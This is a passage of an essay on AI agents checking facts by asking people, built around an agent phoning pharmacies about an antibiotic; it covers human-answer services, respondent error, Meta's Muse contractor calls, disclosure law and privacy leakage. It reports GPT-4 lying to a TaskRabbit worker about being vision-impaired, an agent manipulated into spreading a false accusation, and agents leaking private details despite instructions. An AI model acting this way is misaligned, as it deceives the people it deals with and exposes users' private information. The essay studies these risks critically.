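With a signed identity, the pharmacy's agent signs its message with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Bansal and colleagues mention a payment protocol from Google that uses signed "Mandates" to authorise purchases by agents. For a stock query, the difficult step is connecting the key to the shop, because a fraudster can create a valid key under a pharmacy's name. The agent making the query therefore needs a register, kept by a licensing body for example,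 that lists which key belongs to which pharmacy.

The low-technology equivalent is for the agent to end the conversation and call back on a number it obtained independently, such as the one on the label of the patient's last prescription. This would have exposed Microsoft's fake auditors, whose victims checked only with the contacts they were given. A new web search is a poor way to find the number, because an attacker who can place one false page at the top of the results can also supply the number.

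Asking sources with opposed interests is the only one of these defences aimed at lies from genuine respondents. Suppose the pharmacy always says yes when it has the box and says yes half the time when it doesn't. A yes then raises the agent's estimate that the box is there from 80% to 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%. Now suppose a rival can see the same stock figures, always says no when the box is gone, and says no half the time when it is there. If the pharmacy says yes and the rival says no, the replies cancel out and the estimate returns to 80%. If the rival admits that the pharmacy has the box, the agent can be certain, because this rival never says yes when the box is gone. This is why admissions against a respondent's own interest are valuable.

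Rivals can rarely see each other's shelves, however, so the approach suits facts that both can observe, such as whether a manufacturer has recalled a batch. The agent also has to take conflicting answers into account. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, the agents followed the first source even though contradictory sources were available.

### Verified respondents can still be wrong

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has reached an impostor who always says yes, and otherwise it has reached a real pharmacist who is right 90% of the time. After a yes, the chance that the box is missing is 5.0%. If a signature rules out the impostor, the chance falls to 2.7%. This helps, but the remaining errors are the pharmacist's own, and proof of identity cannot reduce them.

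Verification could make an agent too trusting. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) describes conflicting evidence. In one study, an endorsement attributed to a verified source reversed most of a model's correct answers, while in another, presenting the user as an expert had a negligible effect. An agent that assumes verified sources tell the truth would give a dishonest pharmacy more influence if the pharmacy's identity had been verified than if it were anonymous.

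A genuine respondent may also be repeating someone else's lie. In another of Microsoft's tests, the attacker manipulated a trusted agent into posting a false accusation against a third agent. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting details, and nothing in the activity led back to the attacker. A signature on the post would have been valid, because the trusted agent really had posted it.

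## How reliable a person's answer is

An honest pharmacist at the right phone number can still give a wrong answer. The 90% accuracy in the examples was an assumption. A real pharmacist's accuracy depends on what the agent asks, how it words the question and whether the pharmacist checks before answering.

People are most worth asking about things that no model can work out from text. They can see the physical world, such as the shelf behind a pharmacy counter. They also know things that nobody has written down, such as which boxes a pharmacist is holding back for regular patients. And they have authority over their own wishes, so the user can decide whether tomorrow is soon enough. But the user has no special knowledge of the pharmacy's stock, and a person who only reads the pharmacy's web page is a reviewer, just as a second model would be.

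### Services that sell human answers

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, comes closest to offering witnesses for hire. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, an agent searches profiles by skill or location through MCP or another programming interface. It then messages someone directly or posts a task with a budget, and people apply. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* says that the customer specifies the proof required and reviews it before releasing the payment, which the platform holds until then. The customer therefore has to check the answer. In one task listed in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a witness has to find out whether a shop address really exists.

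Humwork mostly supplies reviewers to AI agents. An agent that gets stuck calls the service through MCP and reaches an engineer, lawyer or other specialist in under 30 seconds, according to Y Combinator's *Humwork*. The expert talks to the agent, not the user, and the reply goes straight into the agent's context. The company calls its experts "verified" but describes no check on their answers. A rival described in Terac's *The Expert Labor MCP* has a moderator screen each submission, and customers pay only for those that pass.

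Duckbill sends people to make phone calls and run errands. According to its *The human API for AI agents*, an agent submits a structured request that includes the outcome that would count as success. Software checks the request and passes it to one of more than 200 operators, who does the work. The agent then receives a structured result with a log of what happened. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент*, reports that Duckbill's chief executive says the company splits tasks into small pieces that an average adult can do reliably. This may reduce slips, but an operator who is told only to ask whether a pharmacy has a box of medicine may not realise that the box it has is the wrong strength.

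The user may never learn that a person was involved. Duckbill's *The Human API* offers a version that hides the company's role completely. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that Meta tested having contractors make some of its Muse agent's calls.

### What independent measurements show

RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but outside studies found little sign of completed work. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Ninety-nine had been posted through programming interfaces rather than the website, although a person could have been behind any of them. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. The homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties", which matched the total number of workers sought across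 the 303 listings; a single listing can seek hundreds of people.

By 31 May the market was larger but not obviously healthier. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings, of which 779 were genuine requests for work, and more than half of those (404) were already marked as cancelled. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and these were posted under 20 displayed names. The labels are unreliable, since in February all 99 listings posted through programming interfaces were labelled "human". Two rival marketplaces had one listing in total.

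Reporters had a similar experience. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who offered to work for $5 an hour. No agent contacted him and he earned nothing in two days. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) retells an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. In it, a researcher downloaded the site's data in February and found more than 400,000 duplicates among 500,000 profiles and no bookings. Artificial Studio sells AI tools and is a second-hand source, but its account fits the other findings.

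YeckehZaare also found that 37.1% of the 779 requests required photos and 10.7% required proof of location. A photo of the shelf is better evidence than a stranger's word because the agent can inspect it. But without proof of place and time, the photo could show another shop or last week's stock. Neither study measured how often workers' answers were right.

The figures for Duckbill all come from the company itself. It reports a 93% resolution rate, a median time of under four hours and a price of $5 per resolution. Its comparisons with AI are inconsistent, though the tasks may differ. On its page for developers, Duckbill says that an agent alone completes 60% of tasks, but elsewhere it gives AI alone a failure rate of 63% and, in a third comparison, a success rate of 17.7%. "Resolved" also doesn't necessarily mean "correct". An operator who reports that an antibiotic is in stock has resolved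 the query even if the report is wrong.

### How honest people get it wrong

People who see a machine's proposed answer tend to confirm it, which is called *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After a training round in which every suggestion was right, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. Checking a shelf is easier than reading a mammogram, so the effect on a pharmacist who looks should be smaller. The greater danger is that a pharmacist who hears "the website says you have it" won't look.

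Too many questions make people careless. *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality in a Web Survey* (Galesic and Bosnjak, 2009) found that answers to later questions were faster, shorter and more uniform than answers to questions near the start. Unlike the questions in a survey, calls to a pharmacist may come from many unrelated agents, so an agent that limits itself to one call a day can't prevent the pharmacist from being tired after the twentieth call from others. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for experiments that measure how fatigue and simultaneous requests affect people who supervise agents, and whether those people detect planted errors.

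A leading question can change what people report having seen. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked one group how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked another group the same question with the word "hit." A week later, 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said they had seen broken glass, compared with 7 of 50 in the "hit" group, although the film showed none. This effect matters most when people answer from memory, because looking again can correct a false impression, as when a pharmacist checks the shelf.

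Strangers may also claim knowledge they don't have. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how well they knew various real and invented financial terms. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiar they claimed to be with the invented terms, regardless of their actual knowledge. Warning them that some terms were fictitious did not remove this link. In another experiment, making people feel more expert in geography led them to claim to know more places that don't exist. So when an agent consults a hired expert, the expert's confidence is weak evidence. It is better to ask how the expert knows, and whether they have checked or are relying on memory.

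### Two ways to ask the pharmacist

The agent can't make the pharmacist less busy, but it can choose its words. Compare these two questions:

- "Your website shows the 500 mg capsules in stock, so you still have them, right?"
- "Could you look at the shelf and tell me how many boxes of the 500 mg capsules you could give a courier today? If you can't check now, please tell me."

A busy pharmacist can answer "yes" to the first question without checking. To answer the second, the pharmacist has to give a number that isn't in the question, and the wording makes it acceptable to admit not knowing.

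Suppose that the pharmacist is right 90% of the time after looking, and that the leading question gets an automatic "yes" half the time. With the same stakes as before (20 for a successful trip, −30 for a wasted one and an 80% chance of stock), the results are:

| | States the expected answer | Asks for a look and a report |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 85% | 90% |
| "Yes" when the shelf is empty | 55% | 10% |
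| Chance of stock after a "yes" | 87% | 97% |
| Value of the reply | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The leading question lowers the pharmacist's accuracy by only 5 points but halves the value of the reply. Since the call costs 2, it is no longer worth making. Accuracy falls only slightly because the medicine is usually in stock, so an automatic "yes" is usually right. The errors are concentrated on days when the shelf is empty, which is when the call matters. The 50% is invented for the example, and real pharmacists may be much harder to lead.

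The agent should eventually mention the website, because the pharmacist might know that its listings lag by a day or that this one refers to a different strength. But it should get the count first, for the same reason that models should vote before they see one another's answers.

A request form can also lead the respondent toward a particular answer. In Duckbill's example of a disputed insurance claim, the request defines success as "claim_approved", which makes sense when the customer wants a particular outcome. But if an agent asked for a stock check and defined success as "in stock", it would be telling the operator which answer to bring back, so a request to check a fact has to count "no" as a success too.

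A well-worded question also fails if the agent mishears the answer. The head of AI Rudder, which sells a phone-calling service for agents, gives an imagined example in LiveNews.co.nz's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026). A restaurant host says "Tuesday at…" and pauses to check, and the agent interrupts to confirm a time the host never gave. An agent that repeats the pharmacist's answer back before hanging up, and waits for the reply, would catch many such errors.

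### When the person asks a chatbot

A person hired to answer an agent's question can paste it into a chatbot and send back the chatbot's answer. The agent may then trust that answer more than if it had asked the chatbot itself, because it seems to come from a person.

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, researchers found signs that people paid to do small online tasks were using it to do the work. In June 2023, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for such tasks, $1 each to summarise medical abstracts. A classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries flagged 33% to 46% of the workers' summaries, depending on how strict it was. The sample was only 46 summaries from 44 workers. The researchers also chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a language model, so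 the share could have been lower for other work.

Later studies found AI-written responses elsewhere. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of them in the studies from after 2022. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid people online for free-text answers, and 44 reported seeing responses written by a language model. These researchers mostly relied on impressions, such as whether the style seemed AI-like, so they may have missed some AI-written responses and wrongly suspected some human ones.

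In the most detailed recent evidence, the rate of suspected AI use depends heavily on which platform the respondents come from. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They logged what people copied and pasted, and flagged those who repeatedly moved text in and out of the survey or who admitted using AI. For the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of people on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research, and 83.7% on MTurk. Both groups had approval rates above 98% from earlier work, so a good rating gave little protection.

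These figures include people who may have used a chatbot only to polish their English, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used one. But the flagged answers differed from the others in ways that are hard to explain by editing alone. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged respondents chose a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 respondents.

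Only 67% of the respondents flagged for chatbot use passed a multiple-choice reading check, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin found that all the current chatbots they tried passed the check, and they suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked through the rest at random. If an agent sends such a person a form with "in stock" and "out of stock" buttons, it might get an answer that neither the person nor a chatbot has checked.

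A respondent may also be fully automated. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that gives plausible survey answers and evades detection, and argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that this overstates the case and conflates separate risks, though one of them works for Prolific, which has an interest in the outcome of this debate. Westwood's work shows that this kind of fraud is possible but not how common it is. Xu and Malkin found no fully automated respondents in their 2025 sample.

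### What this does to independence

Suppose the agent hires a stranger to visit the pharmacy. If the stranger looks at the shelf and is right 90% of the time, a "yes" raises the agent's estimate from 80% to 97%. But a stranger who asks a chatbot will answer "yes" because the chatbot repeats the same outdated web page. If 8% of the people on the platform do this, a "yes" raises the estimate to 95%. If 84% do, it raises the estimate to only 82%, and the agent has paid for almost no information. The 8% and 84% figures are for survey answers and may not apply to errands, but the calculation shows why the agent needs to know how the respondent got the answer.

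Hiring more people may not make the answer more reliable. Xu and Malkin measured how similar in meaning the answers to one open question were, and found an average similarity of 0.535 among the flagged answers and 0.347 among the others. If an agent asks five strangers who all consult chatbots, their errors will be correlated, like those of a panel of models, and if they all use the same chatbot, the agent has in effect asked it five times. The answers may not even come from separate people, since 40.8% of the MTurk respondents, but none of the Prolific respondents, came from closely related internet addresses, which can be a sign of coordination.

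Simple measures to stop people using AI have mixed results. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 people they had asked not to use AI and four of the 50 they had not asked, a difference that could be due to chance. On MTurk, they blocked copying and pasting, but estimated that at least 27.5% of people may still have used a language model. There, 29.4% of responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

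For a fact about the physical world, the agent can ask for evidence that a chatbot doesn't have, such as a photo taken today that shows the shelf and the shop's name. This makes cheating harder but not impossible, because image generators can fake photos. It is more difficult to tell whether expert advice is a person's own, because an engineer who reads code and an engineer who pastes it into a chatbot may send back similar text. An agent that wants an expert's own judgement depends on the service to monitor its experts.

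### Why simulated people are easier to ask

The main tests of whether agents ask well largely leave out these problems. HiL-Bench and Ask2Decide both use a language model to play the person. HiL-Bench's simulated human answers every relevant question correctly, so both versions of the pharmacy question would get the same reply, and the agent loses nothing by asking a leading question. The simulated human also never tires, guesses or consults a chatbot. The benchmark therefore makes asking look more reliable than it may be with real people.

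In Ask2Decide, the final plans were nearly as good with real people as with the simulated user, even though the people far more often left out facts that would have corrected a mistake. But those participants had the relevant facts in front of them. A more realistic test of verification would include respondents who have to go and check, and some who say "yes" without checking.

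## What asking costs the people who are asked or talked about

A real pharmacist loses time by answering, and the patient who needs the antibiotic may lose some privacy, whereas the simulated people in those benchmarks lose nothing. Both losses count against premise 5 of the argument for asking, that asking does not itself harm anyone.

The person who answers an agent's call has an interest in deciding how to spend their time, and in knowing whether a machine is asking and for whom. The person the question is about, who may never hear of the call, has an interest in who learns what about them. Protecting one of these interests can damage another. For example, an agent that withholds a patient's name from a pharmacist protects the patient but tells the pharmacist less about who is asking.

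### Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud and uses a browser that the user can watch. Within days, Meta began giving users a feature that let Muse call US businesses to book a haircut, collect quotes or check whether a store had an item in stock.

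KSL's *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report based on internal company posts, says that some businesses refused to talk to the agent. One employee had Muse call his insurance company and wrote that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI." To get around such problems, Meta turned on "human agent calls" for half of its employees in mid-September, which let Muse pass a request to a contractor who made the call. Employees who objected could join an opt-out group.

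A Meta vice president wrote that human callers brought the success rate up to 95–98% in some tests, but gave no figure for the AI beyond saying its rate was lower. As with Duckbill's resolution rate, success doesn't necessarily mean a correct answer.

Koebler, who reported the story for 404 Media, quotes a message about a tester who shared information believing that only the AI would handle it, and learned only afterwards that a person had made the call. Meta assured staff that the contractors had a lot of training to keep data safe, and an employee replied that training "is not a [security] mechanism". Another employee warned in the posts seen by Reuters that "we are one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers." A third had asked Muse to negotiate his cable bill, and the transcript showed that the contractor had made a racist reference during the call.

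The vice president admitted that it was "a miss" to start the test without proper disclosures and said that Meta had withdrawn the feature for now. She also apologised to the employee who reported the racist remark and promised that the contractor would not work on Meta projects again. A Meta spokesperson described employees' response to the test as "overwhelmingly positive" and said the company would release the feature only with proper disclosures. The internal posts concern calls made for employees, so they don't show that contractors handled ordinary users' errands. Keverenge reports that in November Meta opened Muse's calling feature to all paying US subscribers.

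The case involves all three interests:

| Interest | When Muse makes the call | When a contractor makes the call |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent's time | A business that doesn't want AI calls can hang up | The business no longer has the cue it used to refuse |
| Knowing who is asking | The business hears that the caller is an AI | The business hears a person, while the user may think the AI called |
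| Privacy | The business and Meta's systems learn about the errand | The contractor learns about it too |

Human callers solved the problem only for Meta. If a business hangs up because it doesn't want its staff to spend time on calls from a machine, a contractor who phones with the same request gets around that refusal.

### A cheap question that takes someone else's time

Agents save their users time. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, Megan Roszak, a business founder in San Francisco, estimates that her agent saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes when it booked an appointment with her electric company. Much of the time an agent saves would otherwise be spent on phone menus and waiting on hold.

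But the agent saves no time for the person who answers. The pharmacist still has to put down a prescription, pick up the phone, look at the shelf and reply. When people made these calls themselves, the effort of phoning limited how many they made. An agent removes that limit because the user only has to type for a few seconds.

The rule for when to ask makes this worse if it counts only the user's costs. In the earlier calculation, a call cost the user 2, and the pharmacist had to be right at least 82% of the time to justify it. If an agent cuts the user's cost to 0.1, just over 73% is enough, and below about 73% the reply has no value. The agent will therefore make almost any call that could change its decision. If the pharmacist's three minutes count as a cost of 3, the careful question is still worth asking, because its reply is worth 3.8 and the two people's costs total 3.1. The leading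 question's reply is worth only 1.9, so asking it leaves the user 1.8 better off but the user and the pharmacist together 1.2 worse off.

The harm grows quickly when many agents behave this way. Suppose 200 people in a town need a scarce antibiotic on the same day. The town has ten pharmacies, each open for eight hours with one person answering the phone, and a call takes three minutes on average. That person can handle c = 20 calls an hour. If n calls arrive each hour at random, and nobody hangs up, queueing theory gives the average time on hold:

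average wait in hours = (n / c) / (c − n)

| Pharmacies called for each patient | Calls per pharmacy per hour | Staff time per pharmacy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 hours | 1 minute |
| 6 | 15 | 6 hours | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 25 | 10 hours, in an 8-hour day | Grows until closing time |

Someone with ten pharmacies to call might give up after two. An agent has little reason not to call them all, since each extra call improves its own user's chances. If agents call six pharmacies instead of two, the number of calls triples, but the wait becomes nine times as long. Agents stay on hold, so the callers who give up are people, including a patient with an urgent question about a dose.

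These numbers are invented, but the scale could be large. *Muse тепер може здійснювати дзвінки до компаній США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts Muse's user count at more than 10 million already, although only paying subscribers can make calls.

### Fewer calls, and older answers

Google makes automated calls to US shops, including to check stock. It tells business owners that it limits how often it calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning. If a single service called each pharmacy in the example once an hour and shared the answers, each pharmacy would get eight calls a day and spend 24 minutes on them instead of ten hours.

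Reusing the pharmacist's answer makes it less reliable. It can be up to an hour old, which matters most for a medicine that sells out quickly, and any mistake in it reaches everyone who relies on it. Even a correct answer can mislead. If the service tells 20 agents that one box is left and all of them book couriers, 19 will pay for a wasted trip. The pharmacist could prevent this by reserving the box, but that takes a separate conversation with the patient who gets it.

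A business can also refuse. Google lets owners turn off its calls in their account settings or tell the caller, "Please stop calling my business." This is a sensible minimum, but it stops only Google's calls, so a pharmacy that hears from ten companies' agents has to refuse ten times. A business that opts out also gives up some control over its listing, since Google uses such calls to keep business details current.

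US rules on withdrawing consent also work caller by caller. Orrick's *FCC extends robocall consent revocation rule waiver to January 2027* (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, has again postponed part of a rule on robocalls (automated calls). Under that part, a consumer's request to stop would apply to all of a caller's future robocalls and automated texts, including unrelated ones. Even after it takes effect, a request made to one company will not apply to another company's agent.

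Many people will hang up. The public already has reason to distrust automated voices. The FCC states in its September fact sheet, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), that it receives more complaints about illegal robocalls than about any other issue. If each call counts as a loss of 2, whether or not the pharmacist stays on the line, and a careful reply counts as a gain of 3.8, calling stops being worthwhile once more than 47% of pharmacies hang up. The agent must also avoid treating a hang-up as a "no", since it gives no information about what the pharmacy has in stock.

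But refusing all calls from agents can shut out people who need the help. Loosemore, who advises organisations on their services, expects agents to greatly increase demand on phone lines (*AI Agents Hit The Phones*, 2026). He also asks whether letting an agent call could be a "reasonable adjustment", a change that British equality law requires an organisation to make so that a disabled person can use its service. People who cannot speak on the phone may depend on agents the most. Loosemore worries that others will misuse the same law to force businesses to deal with their agents. A business could meet both concerns by offering a text channel that doesn't tie up its phone line.

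### The right to know who is asking

A respondent who knows that the caller is an AI can decide whether to answer, speak so that software will understand, and ask who will keep the recording. The law protects this interest in disclosure much better in Europe than in the United States.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that an amendment in July moved the Act's main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay this duty. The only delay within Article 50 was for providers of older generative systems, who had until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on their output. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or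 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), an agent that deals with people while carrying out a task, such as making a booking, must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. On the phone, it should do so in words at the start of the call, since a tone alone is not enough. It must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. If a provider can't predict whether a person or a machine will answer, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever a person is reasonably likely to be involved.

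The duty to name the agent's principal goes beyond the text of Article 50(1), which mentions only the interaction with an AI. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and courts may read the Article more narrowly. The duty falls on the provider, so it still applies when a private individual sends the agent on a personal errand.

The European Commission also wants an agent to identify itself to its own user at key steps, including when it relies on another AI system's output instead of a person's direct answer. If agents also made the source clear, a user who reads "confirmed in stock" could learn whether a pharmacist or the pharmacy's bot had confirmed it. But the duty doesn't cover exchanges between machines whose output is not meant to reach people, or replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent. A contractor who makes the call is not an AI system, so Article 50(1) would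 not have required Muse's human callers to announce anything to the businesses they phoned.

US federal law focuses more on consent and on who is responsible for a call. Consumer Finance Monitor's *TCPA unsolicited robocall ban now includes AI generated voices* (2024) reports that the FCC ruled on 8 February 2024 that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's restrictions on artificial voices apply to AI-generated voices. Callers therefore need prior consent, except for emergencies and exempt calls. JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* adds that the message must identify the entity responsible for it, but a message can do that without disclosing that the voice is artificial. The Act's consent rule mainly protects mobile phones and home lines, so it usually doesn't cover a call to a pharmacy's ordinary landline, though it may cover the same call to a shopkeeper's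 mobile.

To close this gap, the FCC has proposed making callers disclose during the call that they are using AI. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, supported the idea in its comments but noted that the risk varies and that many calls with AI voices only give simple information, such as the time of a medical appointment. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* also lists a bill, H.R. 1027, that would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human.

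State laws fill only part of the gap because legislators wrote them mostly to protect consumers from companies' bots. California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits passing off a bot as a human online to promote a sale or influence a vote. Utah's law requires a business to disclose that it is using generative AI if a consumer clearly asks. Maine's 2025 law requires businesses to tell consumers they are dealing with a chatbot if they might otherwise take it for a human. These laws weren't written for cases like a patient's agent phoning a pharmacy, where the consumer uses the bot and a worker may be misled. State rules on automated calls may matter more in practice. Google doesn't offer its calls in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska, though it gives no reason.

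### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The best-known case of an AI misleading a respondent about what it was comes from a test of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center, an outside group whose evaluation team later became METR, to study whether the model could acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In one task, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs.

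The worker asked the model, half joking, whether it was a robot. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, when the evaluators had the model reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker supplied the solution.

People helped the model hire the worker, though the story is often retold as if an AI had hired and tricked someone on its own. According to the evaluators, the model had no working tool for browsing the web, so a researcher operated the browser for it. The suggestion to use TaskRabbit also came from a human. The model did come up with the lie itself, and nobody had told it to deceive the worker. The test therefore showed that a model would invent a human identity when honesty might get in the way of its task, but not that it could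 have found, hired and paid the worker by itself.

Agents in 2026 have the phone and browser tools that GPT-4 lacked, but people hanging up on Muse shows that honesty can still get in the way of the task. A company that rewards its agent only for completed calls would give it a reason to avoid the disclosure. This is an argument for having ordinary software, rather than the model, play the opening announcement.

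### What a stock question gives away

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of *contextual integrity* helps explain the patient's interest. It holds that information should flow only as the setting in which people shared it allows. A patient who tells a doctor about an infection expects the doctor to tell a pharmacist but not the patient's employer. Sharing the same information can therefore be proper in one conversation and violate the patient's privacy in another.

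To judge a flow of information, one has to specify the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it moves. In the pharmacy errand, the sender is the agent and the person is the patient, but the rest varies:

| Recipient | What the recipient needs | What would break the patient's expectations |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy that will dispense the medicine | Prescription, name, time of collection | Use of the details for advertising |
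| Nine other pharmacies | Medicine, strength, quantity | The patient's name |
| A contractor who makes the call | The question to ask | The rest of the patient's conversation with the agent |
| The courier | Two addresses and a collection code | The name of the medicine |

A question about a medicine can reveal a diagnosis without mentioning it, because some medicines treat only a few conditions. Suppose 1 in 200 people has a certain illness. In a given month, 1 in 10 of them asks a pharmacy about a particular medicine, compared with 1 in 10,000 other people, who need it for something else. Among 200,000 people, 100 of the 1,000 with the illness will ask, and so will about 20 of the other 199,000. Someone who learns that a named person asked can raise their estimate of the chance that this person has the illness from 0.5% to about 83%. A question about a common antibiotic reveals much less,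 since people take it for many infections.

Leaving out the patient's name may not make the question anonymous. Keverenge reports that Google's Call for Me feature calls from the user's own phone number, so a pharmacy could match the number to its customer records. Google also monitors and records the automated calls it makes from Search and Maps. EU disclosure puts the pharmacist's right to know in direct conflict with the patient's privacy. If an agent calling for a patient has to say on whose behalf it is calling, it identifies the patient to every pharmacy it tries.

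### How much agents disclose

Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested whether models share personal details only where appropriate. They gave models a stored profile of an imaginary user and a series of tasks, each of which called for some details and not others. Their benchmark, CIMemories, counts a violation when a detail reaches a recipient who shouldn't have it. GPT-5 leaked only 0.1% of details after one task but 9.6% after 40, and the figure rose to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. The worst model reached 69%. A low rate per message can be misleading because a single disclosure is enough to expose a fact, and an agent that runs errands every day has many chances to make one.

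Agents also reveal a lot of private information to one another. Juneja and colleagues (2025) built MAGPIE, a set of 200 tasks in which agents have to cooperate while each holds private information. GPT-5 revealed up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%, even though the researchers had explicitly told them not to.

AgentLeak, a 2026 benchmark, checked for private information in the final outputs of teams of AI agents and in the messages the agents sent one another. It tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on scenarios in fields such as healthcare and finance. Private information appeared in 27.2% of final outputs and 68.8% of messages between agents. These models are old, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but the difference matters for verification queries because they are also messages sent before the final output. If the final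 report says only that one box is left and a courier is booked for five, the user can't tell from it whether the agent mentioned the diagnosis to the pharmacy's bot.

### Asking for less

The simplest remedy is for the agent to leave out details the respondent doesn't need, but this can make the answer worse. A pharmacy may be holding a box of medicine for its regular patients, so an agent that doesn't name the patient may get a "yes" that doesn't apply to that patient.

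Suppose, as before, that there is an 80% chance the pharmacy can supply this patient, and that a full question gets the right answer 90% of the time. An anonymous question also gets a "yes" 90% of the time when the pharmacy can supply the patient, but because of the reserved boxes, it gets a "yes" half the time when the pharmacy can't. The agent should still cancel after a "no", and sending the courier after a "yes" gives an expected value of 0.72 × 20 − 0.10 × 30 = 11.4. The anonymous reply is therefore worth only 1.4, compared with 3.8 for the full one. With a call cost of 2, an agent that protects the patient this way shouldn't call.

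Asking in stages avoids most of this loss. The agent first asks whether the pharmacy has the medicine in the right strength. If it does, the agent gives the patient's name and asks whether the pharmacy would release the box to a courier. If each pharmacy has a one in five chance of having a scarce medicine, the agent will need five calls on average to find it. Naming the patient at the start of each call would tell all five pharmacies who needs the medicine, instead of only the last one. Asking in stages makes the call slightly longer when the answer is yes.

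Hiding the real question among others is a poorer solution because it takes more of the other person's time. If an agent asks about three medicines, it is harder for the pharmacist to guess which one the patient needs, but the pharmacist has to check three shelves.

Developers can also limit what the agent is able to reveal. Bagdasarian and colleagues (2024) built AirGapAgent, in which a separate model selects the details a task requires before the agent speaks to anyone outside. In their test, an ordinary agent based on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private data, but only 45% after a single manipulative message. With the separate selection step, the agent protected 97% against the same attack, because it couldn't reveal data it had never received. The drawback is that the agent may lack details it needs when a conversation takes an unexpected turn. If the pharmacist asks whether the patient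 is allergic to penicillin, an agent without the patient's records has to ask the user before it can find out whether the medicine on the shelf is suitable.

Training can teach a model to judge which details suit each recipient. Lan and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for reasoning about this, using only about 700 artificial examples, and reduced improper disclosure without making the models worse at their tasks. This balances privacy and usefulness better than a blanket instruction to say less, but the model still decides what to disclose. When a patient wants to keep a diagnosis from everyone but the pharmacist, it is safer for the agent to ask the patient before making the first call, which takes the patient only a moment and doesn't take up the pharmacist's time.

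## Who oversees the exchange and answers for it

Premise 6 of the argument for asking requires that someone can check the exchange and answer for it. The pharmacist doesn't fill this role, even though the agent consulted them before it spent any money, because they heard only one question about one medicine. To oversee the errand, a person would have to know what the agent is trying to do, see what it has done so far and be able to stop it.

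### Answering a question is not overseeing a task

Suppose a software fault makes the agent lose track of its bookings, so it phones ten pharmacies in turn and sends a courier to each. All ten pharmacists check the shelf and truthfully say they have a box. The user pays for ten couriers, and no pharmacist could have noticed the fault, because each call sounded ordinary.

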